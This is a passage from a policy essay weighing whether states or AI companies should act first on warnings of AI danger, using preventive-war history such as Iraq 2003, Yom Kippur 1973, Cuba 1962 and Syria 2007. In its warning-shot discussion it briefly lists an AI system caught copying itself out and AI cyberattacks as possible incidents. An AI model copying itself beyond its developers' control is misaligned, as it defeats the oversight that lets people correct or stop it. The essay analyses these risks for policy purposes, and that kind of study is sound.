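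Because allies are less likely to support a preventive attack, RAND suggests preparing forces that can operate without their help, such as aircraft that fly from the sea or over very long distances. A state that wants war may also try to manoeuvre its rival into starting it. Levy describes this as a way to shift the blame and gain support at home and abroad, and gives Germany in 1914 as an example.

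Weak states have the most to lose if attacking first drives away their allies, because they need allies more than most states do. Yet Lindley found that the states that began preemptive and preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. The fear of losing allies therefore does not restrain every government that has reason to feel it.

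An AI company has partners too, mainly its investors, staff, large customers and suppliers of computing power. Investors who paid for rapid growth did not agree to a long pause, and they can invest in a competitor instead. Researchers can leave for a laboratory that is still training models. Unlike allied governments, these partners can withdraw without a vote or a public explanation. But some of them might reward restraint. Employees who joined a company because of its safety promises may be more likely to leave if it ignores an alarming result than if it pauses.

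### Legitimacy and the law of self-defence

The UN Charter allows a state to use force if the Security Council authorises it or if the state is acting in self-defence. RAND considers authorisation highly unlikely for a preemptive or preventive attack. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before an attack.

Those who think a state may strike first in self-defence usually rely on the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a steamboat of that name, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lindley summarises the test that lawyers derive from the case: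 the attack must be imminent, striking first must be necessary, and the force must be proportionate to the threat.

*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of the Use of Force in International Law*, reports that only a minority now think a state must suffer an attack before it can respond with force, and that another minority think preventive self-defence is lawful. Most of the disagreement is about how near the threat must be. Eckert and Mofidi, who examined the legal case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, hold that a valid claim of preemptive self-defence requires an imminent threat.

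A threat that grows over several years rarely passes this test. A rival may spend years building data centres and training models without deciding to attack anybody, and even a finished model is only a means of attack. RAND reports that most legal scholars think the amount of harm a threat could do has no bearing on whether a state may strike first. On that view, even if superintelligence could kill everyone, that would not make an attack on a laboratory lawful.

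Some scholars have proposed a looser rule that would let a state act when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, even if the attack is not yet near. This rule would suit AI better, because a government could argue that nobody can recall a model once its developer has copied it to many places. When RAND reviewed these proposals in 2006, none had gained widespread acceptance.

Betts doubts that any of this law restrains governments directly. He knew of no case in which a government decided it needed a war and then held back because international law forbade it. He argues that leaders decide what they think is right and then find a lawyer to say the law allows it. He makes an exception for domestic law, since Congress can remove a president who breaks it.

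If Betts is right, the law by itself does little to deter a leader from acting first, but it can still matter through other people's reactions. RAND argues that legality affects whether an attack seems legitimate, and therefore how much political damage the attacker suffers. Allies who want to stay out can point to the law, and so can opponents at home. This matters much less to a leader who does not need their support.

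A company can restrain itself with almost no loss of legitimacy. It needs no legal justification for delaying its own model, so the imminence test does not apply. It might have to explain the lost revenue to shareholders, but that is much easier than defending an attack on another country. Legitimacy becomes a problem again when a company asks a government to restrict its competitors. Even if its evidence is good, people will suspect that it wants the competitors' customers. A company that broke into a competitor's computers to stop a dangerous project would be committing a crime.

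### Whether a warning shot would be enough

People who accept that these costs are high may still hope for an event so alarming that the costs stop mattering. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines this hope using eight criteria. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough for a response to help. It must be visceral, and sudden enough that people do not gradually get used to it. It must also be unexpected, because an event that people already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and it must produce a backlash against further AI development. Finally, a workable policy must be ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

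The post grades several kinds of event on the first seven criteria but not the eighth, because the eighth depends little on the event.

| Event | Criteria it meets most easily | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone creates with AI | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Attribution, backlash, perhaps timing |
| AI in military command | Likely, since it is already in use | Visceral, sudden, backlash |
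| Armed robots in war or policing | Visceral | Sudden, attribution, backlash |
| Much better drone software written by AI | May come early | May look like normal progress; backlash |
| AI cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Likely, visceral, attribution | Sudden, unexpected, backlash |

The pandemic would be the most shocking of these, but it might be impossible to trace. Scientists have not settled the origins of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, and showing that AI helped to design a pathogen would be harder still. The response might also have little to do with AI. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. If they did respond to the next one, they might well use more AI to develop treatments and detect outbreaks.

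Military uses have the opposite problem, because people can see that AI is involved and many of them like the results. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps select targets. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. A public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will probably want more machines. Drone software good enough to defeat a much larger force would alarm the losing side, but that side's government might react by trying to catch up.

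Cyberattacks come closest to meeting the criteria. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the south-eastern United States, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's control systems. An attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* infers from these cases that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. But people already expect cyberattacks, and each one makes the next less surprising. Companies can also argue that the best defence against an AI attacker is a better AI, though the post suggests this argument will fail at some point if the disruption continues.

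Backlash is a weakness in every row, partly because of how the post defines success. Success means an immediate halt to more capable general AI, and backlash means hostility to further development, which is close to the outcome being predicted. A pandemic that led every country to regulate DNA synthesis would count as a failure by this standard, though the regulation might save millions of lives.

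The post also argues for its criteria without testing them against many past disasters. A better test would compare disasters that led to strict rules, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, with disasters that did not, and count how many criteria each met. The criteria may be helpful but not necessary. If an event had to meet all seven and had an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it would have only about a 21% chance of meeting them all. But great severity might make up for an event being expected or hard to trace.

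There may also be many events. An appendix to the post lists 16 other possible warning shots, including an AI system caught copying itself out and one that breaks widely used encryption. If each of the 16 had an independent 5% chance of bringing an effective response, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 56%. The chances are surely not independent, since whatever makes governments ignore one incident will tend to make them ignore the next. Still, grading events separately is a poor guide to their combined effect. The post accepts that progress might come through several smaller steps, and claims only that it is "quite plausible" that no single warning shot will work.

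None of the eight criteria concerns who would bear the burden of moving first. An event could meet all of them and still leave each government hoping that another would impose limits first. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests how an incident could make it easier to go first. It argues that governments are often reactive by design and find it hard to justify acting on a future scenario, but after an incident they can say they are responding to a failure that has already happened.

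In the decision rule, an incident could therefore lower C as well as raise p, while a worrying test result seldom does both. A government that restricts AI after a disaster looks less alarmist, and its allies can support it more easily. A company that pauses would get the same benefit only if the incident had also frightened its customers and investors, who could otherwise still move to a competitor.

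## The view that holding back is often the right decision

The disadvantages of moving first can also help by stopping a government or company from acting on a false warning. Recipients usually can't tell whether a warning is true, so deciding not to act may be sound even if it looks terrible afterwards.

### A rival that may be arming in secret

Holding back is hardest to defend when a rival could be building something dangerous without anyone noticing. Debs and Monteiro analyse this situation as a game between two states in *Known Unknowns* (*International Organization*, 2014). Scholars had thought that a large, rapid shift in power caused by economic growth was enough to start a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come instead from military investment, which a state chooses to make and a rival can deter by threatening to attack.

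A simplified version of the game has a weaker state and a stronger one, and runs as follows:

1. The weaker state decides whether to pay for new weapons.
2. If it has armed, the stronger state may or may not find evidence. If it has not, there is nothing to find.
3. The stronger state attacks or holds back.
4. If there was no attack and the weaker state has armed, the balance of power shifts and it can demand concessions.

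The two states can't easily settle this by agreement, because nobody could hold the weaker state to its promises once it had become stronger.

Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the stronger state is certain to notice any arming. The weaker state knows that arming would bring an attack, so it does not arm, and the stronger state has no reason to attack. If arming can stay hidden, the weaker state may be tempted to finish its weapons before anyone can respond. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that has not armed.

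Some invented numbers show how often that could happen. Suppose the stronger state loses 100 if its rival arms successfully and 20 if it attacks, and an attack always works. The weaker state gains 100 if it arms successfully, loses 10 by trying to arm, and loses 80 if the stronger state attacks, whether or not it has armed. If the chance of detection is above 50%, the weaker state expects to lose by arming, even if the stronger state attacks only when it finds evidence, so both sides stay at peace.

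Now suppose the chance of detection is only 20%. If the weaker state always armed, the stronger state would always attack. If the weaker state never armed, the stronger state would never attack, and arming in secret would be worth the risk. In the only stable outcome, both states act unpredictably, and the weaker state arms about 24% of the time. When the stronger state finds nothing, it attacks about 84% of the time, even though it thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival has armed, so four out of five of those attacks hit a state that has not armed.

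More effective attacks make these mistakes more common. If an attack worked only half the time, the stronger state would have to be 40% sure before attacking, and three in five of its attacks on suspicion would be mistaken, rather than four in five. Better tools for sabotaging AI projects could similarly lead states to sabotage more projects that are harmless.

The attacks in this example are rational, but they gain the stronger state very little. When it finds nothing, it expects to lose 20 whether it attacks or holds back. It attacks because a rival that expected it to hold back would always arm. Inspections that raised the chance of detection above 50% would remove the rival's reason to arm, so the stronger state would do better to pay any price below 20 for them. A government that cannot see what a rival's AI models can do is in much the same position, so the example gives it a strong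 reason to seek inspections before considering an attack on the rival's data centres.

Other kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states don't know future shifts in power in advance and have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. Fear of a stronger future rival can still cause war, but earlier models predicted too much war because they left this uncertainty out. Uncertainty about whether a rival has a secret AI project can tempt a government to attack on suspicion, but uncertainty about how much power the project would bring is a reason to wait.

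### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry, the agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a device by the end of the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, that it was producing chemical weapons again, and that it probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons.

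The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991. It also found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no mobile plants for making them, and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

The agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. According to the WMD Commission, this experience strongly influenced their later assessments. Their suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons again was reasonable, but it became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have them.

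Most agencies thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for conventional rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called this explanation a cover story, so even evidence against their theory seemed to support it. If they would have counted any evidence as support, the evidence gave them no reason to believe the theory.

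Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations, but nobody told him. The WMD Commission noted that daily reports on one topic can seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure of a claim, and a source is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the reader's confidence to 67%. Five repetitions of that report should leave it at 67%, but a reader who mistakes them for five independent reports will be 97% sure. A minister who reads several articles about the same laboratory test of an AI model could make the same mistake.

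People still disagree about whether the government exaggerated the threat on purpose. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on analysts. Kreps, a political scientist who reviewed a collection of essays on the subject, says its contributors disagree. Chaim Kaufmann argues that officials had already chosen their policy and then picked intelligence for its political usefulness. Robert Jervis argues that the mistake was honest, because Saddam Hussein's record made the threat plausible and almost everyone read the evidence the same way. If Kaufmann is right, Iraq is a poorer guide to what happens when sincere people receive a false warning. Kreps adds that scholars who generalise from Iraq alone may expect exaggeration too often.

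### What the mistake cost

Arab News' *Iraq WMD failures shadow US intelligence 20 years later* puts American military deaths at 4,500. It estimates that the invasion, the occupation and the later fight against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria together cost the United States about $2 trillion. It also reports that as many as 300,000 civilians died in two decades of conflict. Cirincione (2026), in *We Warned You. The Iraq War Was a Disaster*, gives higher figures from Brown University's Costs of War Project, of almost $3 trillion and more than 550,000 direct deaths. Cirincione was one of several experts who argued in 2003 that the government was exaggerating the nuclear threat. American leaders were warned about both Iraq's weapons and the consequences of invading, and they acted on the wrong warning.

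The Iraq War also made it harder for the United States to get help in later crises. In August 2013, after a chemical attack on civilians in Damascus, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to approve air strikes on the Syrian government. He told MPs that "the Iraq episode" had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion (Channel 4, 2013). He lost by 285 votes to 272 (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013). No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since 1782 (Strong, *Interpreting the Syria vote*, 2015). President Obama, who had lost his main ally, postponed American strikes indefinitely.

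James Strong read the whole debate and found that many MPs doubted intervention because of Iraq. MPs also mentioned Afghanistan and Libya, and some objected to following an American timetable. The vote was close enough that Iraq may have decided it, but so may several other factors.

Allies also doubted American intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A press account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) describes a meeting at which only the British and the Baltic states fully accepted the American warning. Officials in Paris and Berlin remembered American claims about Iraq, and some also remembered that Washington had recently overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) adds that some allies' own assessments indicated that Russia would not invade, while others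 were unwilling to take American and British statements on faith. As a result, NATO and the European Union were slower to support Ukraine than they might have been.

This is the damage to credibility that RAND predicted in 2006, and it was still there 19 years after the invasion of Iraq. But Chatham House thinks that the accuracy of the warnings about Ukraine, and the openness with which the two governments shared them, may have restored trust. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how President Biden released declassified intelligence to the public and shared more with allies, partly to unite NATO. In RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025), the former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu says that American intelligence combined with information from partners enabled the alliance to raise the alert.

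### Missed warnings and false alarms

Research on warnings has concentrated on surprise attacks that governments failed to prevent. After almost any such attack, investigators can find somebody who saw it coming, which makes it seem that leaders should have listened. But investigators seldom look for similar warnings that leaders ignored and that proved false.

Suppose a government receives 100 similar warnings, of which 10 are true, and ignores them all. Anyone who studies the 10 disasters that follow will find an ignored warning before each one. But if each disaster causes a loss L of 100, and acting on a warning has a cost C of 20 and prevents half the loss when the warning is true, then acting on all 100 warnings would cost 2,000 and save only 500. Ignoring them all was the better policy, unless the government had some way of telling true warnings from false ones.

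Over-reactions are less famous, but some have been very expensive. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly forecast that swine flu would spread widely, but it was slow to recognise and communicate that the disease was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. In April 2010 European authorities closed much of the continent's northern airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland, because their guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration. The closure disrupted 10 million passengers' journeys and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. Within five days the authorities began reopening the airspace according to how much ash was present.

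Recent experience is one of the conditions that can lead to both under-reaction and over-reaction. American experts had seen the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center fail and the police catch most of the attackers, so they thought jihadist terrorism was under control. Epidemiologists had learned from avian flu to act early and decisively, and they applied that lesson to a much milder virus. A government might become complacent after several AI incidents that cause little harm, while a serious incident might lead it to over-react to the next one.

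Divided responsibilities can lead an organization to miss a real threat or to act when it should hold back. Before the attacks of September 2001, neither the FBI nor the CIA had clear responsibility for the whole threat, and both missed parts of it. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon controlled most of the planning, so the State Department's knowledge of sectarian tensions had little influence. An AI company could miss a threat if the people who test its models have no contact with those who decide on releases. It could act too readily if it left the whole decision to a team that is responsible only for preventing accidents and never has to consider the downsides of delay.

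Leaders' preferences also affect which warnings they believe. Before 2008, banks that were making money from risky mortgage products did not want to hear about the danger, whereas the American government was eager to believe the worst about Iraq. An AI company has a financial reason to discount an alarming test result for its own model and to believe one for a competitor's model, and critics already say that safety proposals serve established companies.

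Nobody knows whether missed warnings or false alarms are more common. But if investigators study only missed warnings, they will keep recommending more warnings and quicker action. Governments that follow this advice may first over-react and then become paralysed, because they will receive more warnings than they can act on.

### The value of waiting

A recipient can also wait for better evidence before deciding. Suppose again that L is 100 and C is 20, that the warning is 50% likely to be true, and that acting now would avert half the loss. The expected gain from acting now is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 5.

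Suppose instead that the recipient waits until it knows whether the warning is true. If the warning is false, the recipient does nothing and saves the 20. If it is true, the recipient acts, but the delay has reduced e, the share of the loss that acting averts. If e is now 0.4, acting averts a loss of 40 and uses up 20, for a net gain of 20. The warning has a 50% chance of being true, so waiting is worth 10.

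| e after waiting | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

The choice therefore depends on how quickly the chance to act disappears. If f is the amount by which e falls during the wait, and acting on a true warning would still be worthwhile at the end of it, waiting is better when:

**(1 − p) × C > p × f × L**

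The left side is the expected saving from not acting on a false warning, and the right side is the expected loss from acting late on a true one. As p rises, waiting becomes harder to justify. If e starts at 0.5, waiting is justified at a p of 50% as long as e falls no lower than 0.3, but at 80% e can fall only to 0.45.

Waiting is useful only if the recipient learns something. When e is 0.4, evidence that is right 75% of the time makes waiting worth 5, the same as acting now. If the evidence is any less reliable, acting now is better.

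Acting on a false warning may also damage credibility, as it did after Iraq. If that damage is an extra loss of 5, the expected gain from acting now falls from 5 to 2.5. Waiting is then equally good even if e falls to 0.25, and it would be better if the loss of credibility were larger.

Waiting means not attacking for a state that suspects a rival, but for a company with an alarming test result it usually means keeping the model back, because a release is much harder to undo than a delay. If the company in the same example can hold a model for a month at a cost of 3, learn the truth, and still avert half the loss by cancelling it, waiting is worth 0.5 × (50 − 20) − 3, or 12, compared with 5 for cancelling at once. The argument for waiting can therefore favour both a short pause by a company and restraint by a state considering sabotage.

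### Whether AI leaves time to learn

Some people reply that there will not be enough time for this with AI. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. If AI systems doing AI research produced superintelligence within months, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is possible, e might fall below 0.2 while a state was still trying to confirm what its rival was doing. In this example, acting would then be unjustified even if the warning were certain.

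This objection is serious, but its strength depends on the kind of warning. A company can repeat a test of its own model in days or weeks, while a government may need years to find out what a foreign laboratory has built, and may never succeed. Waiting is therefore more useful to a company worried about its own model than to a state worried about a secret project.

False alarms often sound urgent too. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof about Iraq, because it "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". American intelligence agencies judged that month that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009, although it could get one sooner by buying nuclear material abroad. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November and, by the time of the invasion, had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.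 Supporters of the war could answer that Iraq had admitted the inspectors only because American troops were gathering nearby, and that the troops could not stay there indefinitely. Still, a few more months of inspections would have cost very little compared with the war.

A claim of urgency does not help anyone tell true alarms from false ones if both are equally likely to include it. The claim may still be correct, so the recipient has to check it separately from the danger itself. Someone who says that there is no time to wait should be able to name the option that is about to disappear and roughly when it will. For example, a company's plan to publish a model's weights next week sets a clear deadline, but a forecast that a rival will have superintelligence in a few years does so only if it also identifies something others can do about it now that will not be possible later.

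## What governments did when they were warned of a threat

On 6 October 1973, a trusted source warned the Israeli government, with only hours to act, that the chance of an attack that day was 99%. Israel still decided not to strike first. This case shows that the costs of acting first can stop leaders who believe a warning. In six other cases, the same costs mattered less to the decision, or leaders also doubted that force would work. All seven cases concern states deciding whether to use force, not companies deciding whether to restrain themselves.

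### Israel, 6 October 1973

Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary woke her by telephone at 3:50 a.m. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had met Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, in London and reported that Egypt and Syria would attack together that evening. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan described the Egyptian plan in detail and gave a 1% chance that President Anwar Sadat would change his mind at the last minute.

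At 8:05 Meir met a few ministers and generals. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, wanted to destroy the Syrian air force at noon and then attack Syria's anti-aircraft missiles, so that Israeli aircraft could operate freely once the war began. According to minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Elazar said this would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives". Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, replied that Israel could not strike first, "not even five minutes beforehand". Meir called a strike "very tempting" but said that the situation was different from 1967, when Israel had struck first, and that other countries would not believe Israel this time.

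Meir was thinking mainly of the United States, whose weapons and diplomatic support she assumed Israel would need within days. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never leave itself open to the charge of starting a war.

Meir gave up a first strike because of the reaction she expected, before anyone in Washington had threatened her. At 10:15 that morning, she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger warned against a strike after Keating had reported to him. In a second call, Kissinger told an Israeli diplomat that he had passed her promise on to the Soviets and the Egyptians.

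Some doubt about the warning remained. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still thought Sadat might back down, and Elazar suggested waiting a few hours in case the Americans confirmed that an attack was certain. RAND lists this doubt as one of Meir's reasons but considers the fear of a bad American reaction more important. The minutes support that ranking, since Dayan's objection applied even five minutes before an attack, when there would be hardly any doubt left.

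The same fear affected the decision to call up reservists, a purely defensive step. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, arguing that a full call-up before any shots were fired would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar answered that people would say so anyway, and that he would rather they said it after Israel had won. Accounts differ on the final number, but Meir leaned towards Elazar, saying that if war came Israel had to be in the best possible position. She was willing to take some political risk to defend the country, but not the larger risk of attacking first.

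Syria and Egypt attacked at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than Dayan had told the cabinet to expect. As Elazar had predicted, Egypt still accused Israel of starting the war, claiming that Israel had made a naval attack in the Gulf of Suez. But Israel could point to its restraint, and that night Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, reminded Kissinger that Israel had held back for political reasons that Kissinger knew about.

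The reward was slow to arrive. Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word* describes Israeli troops running out of ammunition on 12 October while they waited for promised American supplies. The airlift began the next day, according to Israel State Archives' *Saturday, 13 October*. Ynetnews' *2nd day* reports that Meir already regretted her decision on 7 October, the day after the war began.

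Golda Meir's original decision not to strike first in the 1973 war may have been right. RAND considers it unclear whether a strike on the morning of the attack would have changed the course of the war, and notes that Israel could absorb a first blow because it held the Sinai desert as a buffer. The Americans did not yet believe that an attack was coming, and a successful strike would have left Israel unable to prove that one had been. The Israeli public later blamed the failure to foresee the attack rather than the decision not to preempt it.

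This is a very clear case of a government that believed a warning but held back for fear of damaging an alliance. The threat was almost certain, the military chief wanted to strike, and the two people who decided against striking gave their reason before they knew how the war would go.

### The United States, October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy was warned two days later. There was no doubt that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. American officials thought an unprovoked Soviet attack unlikely, so a strike on the sites would have been preventive.

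Kennedy secretly taped many of his advisers' meetings. *Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) uses the recordings to trace how one objection to a strike developed. At the first meeting, on 16 October, almost everyone favoured bombing the missile sites without notice. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, wanted an invasion. That evening he wondered aloud whether the United States could "sink the Maine again or something", meaning stage an incident like the loss of the battleship that led to war with Spain in 1898. Other officials were already worried about allies. After the morning meeting, according to *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali and Zelikow), the State Department was to study how to act without surprising them and possibly losing their support.

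The next day John McCone, the head of the CIA, put the objection in moral terms. He wrote that the United States should not attack without warning and then live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment" indefinitely. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had killed more than 2,400 Americans, and Kennedy's generation regarded it as the model of treachery. But McCone supported a massive strike on Cuba if the Soviet and Cuban leaders were first given 24 hours to start removing the missiles and refused.

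On 18 October George Ball, the under secretary of state, told the group that one might expect the Soviet Union, but not the United States, to strike without warning. Until then President Kennedy had pointed out that, given advance notice, Khrushchev might hide the missiles or threaten Berlin in return. After Ball spoke, Kennedy began to favor giving notice, and described a plan to announce the discovery on Friday and bomb on Saturday. "It isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense," he said. "We've told everybody." He conceded that the only advantage of a warning was solidarity with allies.

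The military case for a strike was also getting weaker. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the generals told Kennedy on 21 October that they assumed Cuba held about 48 missiles, of which they had found about 30. General Maxwell Taylor said a strike could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles, or 27, which would leave 21 of the 48. Between 8 and 12 missiles were probably operational already. Taylor and the others also believed that the first strike would lead to more strikes and then, inevitably, to an invasion.

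At the same meeting Robert Kennedy, who had completely changed his mind, argued against the strike because it would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and might provoke a Soviet response that ended in nuclear war. The next day the president combined the political and military arguments, saying that the United States would have had "all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor and not have finished the job".

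It is hard to tell from that sentence which consideration decided the matter. In the decision rule, C was high and e was low, and either might have been enough. Tierney argues that the comparison with Pearl Harbor would have ruled out a surprise strike even without the other objections. He is less sure that it was necessary, because the wish to let Soviet personnel escape might have had the same effect. In his account, the comparison also indirectly helped the case for a blockade, because once Kennedy had rejected a surprise attack, the only kind of air strike left was one with notice. That strike would have had to be much larger, since Cuban air defences would be ready, and it would have been less likely to find all the missiles.

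The recordings do not quite support the claim of sufficiency. They show Kennedy changing his mind straight after Ball spoke, but also just after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had told him that the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning. A few hours' notice was also enough to make Kennedy more comfortable with an attack, and he considered one again on those terms on 20 October. If such short notice can largely prevent the damage to a government's reputation, concern about that damage affects how the government attacks more than whether it attacks.

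Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison silly. He argued that the Japanese had attacked without provocation thousands of miles from home, whereas the Soviet Union was secretly placing missiles 90 miles from the American coast. Tierney agrees that the parallel was superficial. It worked because these men remembered 1941 so strongly, so another government facing the same choice might not have felt the same reluctance.

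On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of weapons shipments to Cuba, and the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, supported it. RAND explains that American diplomats had sought this support to limit damage to their country's image. The blockade gave both sides time, though it did not by itself remove any missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. In return Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

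Kennedy therefore acted on the warning, and acted first. His advisers had quickly rejected doing nothing because they expected both voters and the Soviet Union to see it as weakness. Striking first would have been politically damaging, so he turned to a milder form of coercion for which he could get regional support.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In 2007 Israel and the United States had the same evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, but only Israel attacked it. On 18 April Israel's defence minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the reactor. According to an account reproduced by the Washington Institute, the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, showed photographs of the site to Vice-President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, in Washington.

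American analysts tried hard to find another explanation for the building and could not, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes. But they also found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and no sign of work on a warhead. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, summed up the evidence for President George W. Bush in four judgements, which the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) lists:

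- high confidence that the building was a reactor
- high confidence that Syria and North Korea had worked together on reactors for ten years
- medium confidence that North Korea had built this one
- low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme.

On 17 June Bush discussed the options with his senior officials. According to The Jewish Chronicle, his adviser Elliott Abrams later said that only Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the site. Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he would take the matter to the United Nations. Olmert replied that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor and would act. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

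Bush gave his reasons in a memoir three years later. TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* reports that he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. He also wrote that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies were willing to call the reactor part of a weapons programme. Hayden told Ynetnews that he had been sure an American strike would lead Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to start an all-out war.

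These reasons are connected. Low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme lowered p, the chance that the warning was true in the sense that mattered. It also made an attack seem less legitimate, because the president would have had to defend it with evidence that his CIA director doubted. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, few people would have given him the benefit of the doubt. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* links the episode to the Bush administration's earlier misuse of intelligence.

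Israel had the same photographs but decided differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor* describes Olmert's answer to the American doubts. He said that the missing weapons team might be hidden inside a secretive Syrian research centre, and that the programme was a danger even if the team was not there. A Syrian bomb would also have threatened Israel far more directly than the United States. Suppose that both governments thought the warning 60% likely to be true, that bombing would avert 80% of the loss, and that the harm from striking would be 20 for each. If the loss was 100 for Israel and 30 for the United States, a strike would avert an expected loss of 48 for Israel but only 14.4 for the United States, so only Israel should have struck. If Bush expected Israel to go ahead anyway, an American strike would have averted even less.

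Israel also reduced the risk of retaliation by staying silent about the attack. It did not publicly take responsibility until March 2018, as Tikvah's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing* (2018) notes. An attack that nobody claims is easier for the victim to ignore, and Assad did not retaliate. Hayden later accepted that Dagan had predicted this correctly and that the CIA's analysts had overestimated the risk.

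### Four other decisions

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, one of the three wars that Reiter counts as preemptive, is the natural comparison for 1973. In May Egypt moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. According to RAND, American officials repeatedly warned Israel not to attack first, and Israeli ministers remembered Washington's anger after Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol waited more than two weeks, although keeping the reserves mobilised disrupted the economy. By June American opposition had softened into what some historians call a "yellow light". The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and Israeli aircraft attacked the next morning.

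Dayan pressed for the 1967 attack as the new defence minister, so temperament does not explain his caution in 1973. Israel's position had changed, partly because of the 1967 war. After it, France stopped supplying Israel with weapons and most of the Soviet bloc broke off relations, which left Israel wholly dependent on American arms. Striking first in 1967 had therefore made it riskier to do so again. Israel also held the Sinai in 1973, which made waiting less dangerous, so comparing the two decisions does not completely isolate the effect of the expected American reaction.

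The United States studied a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. Kennedy believed that a nuclear-armed China would be a great menace, and in July 1963 he asked his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged a conventional air attack feasible but recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons.

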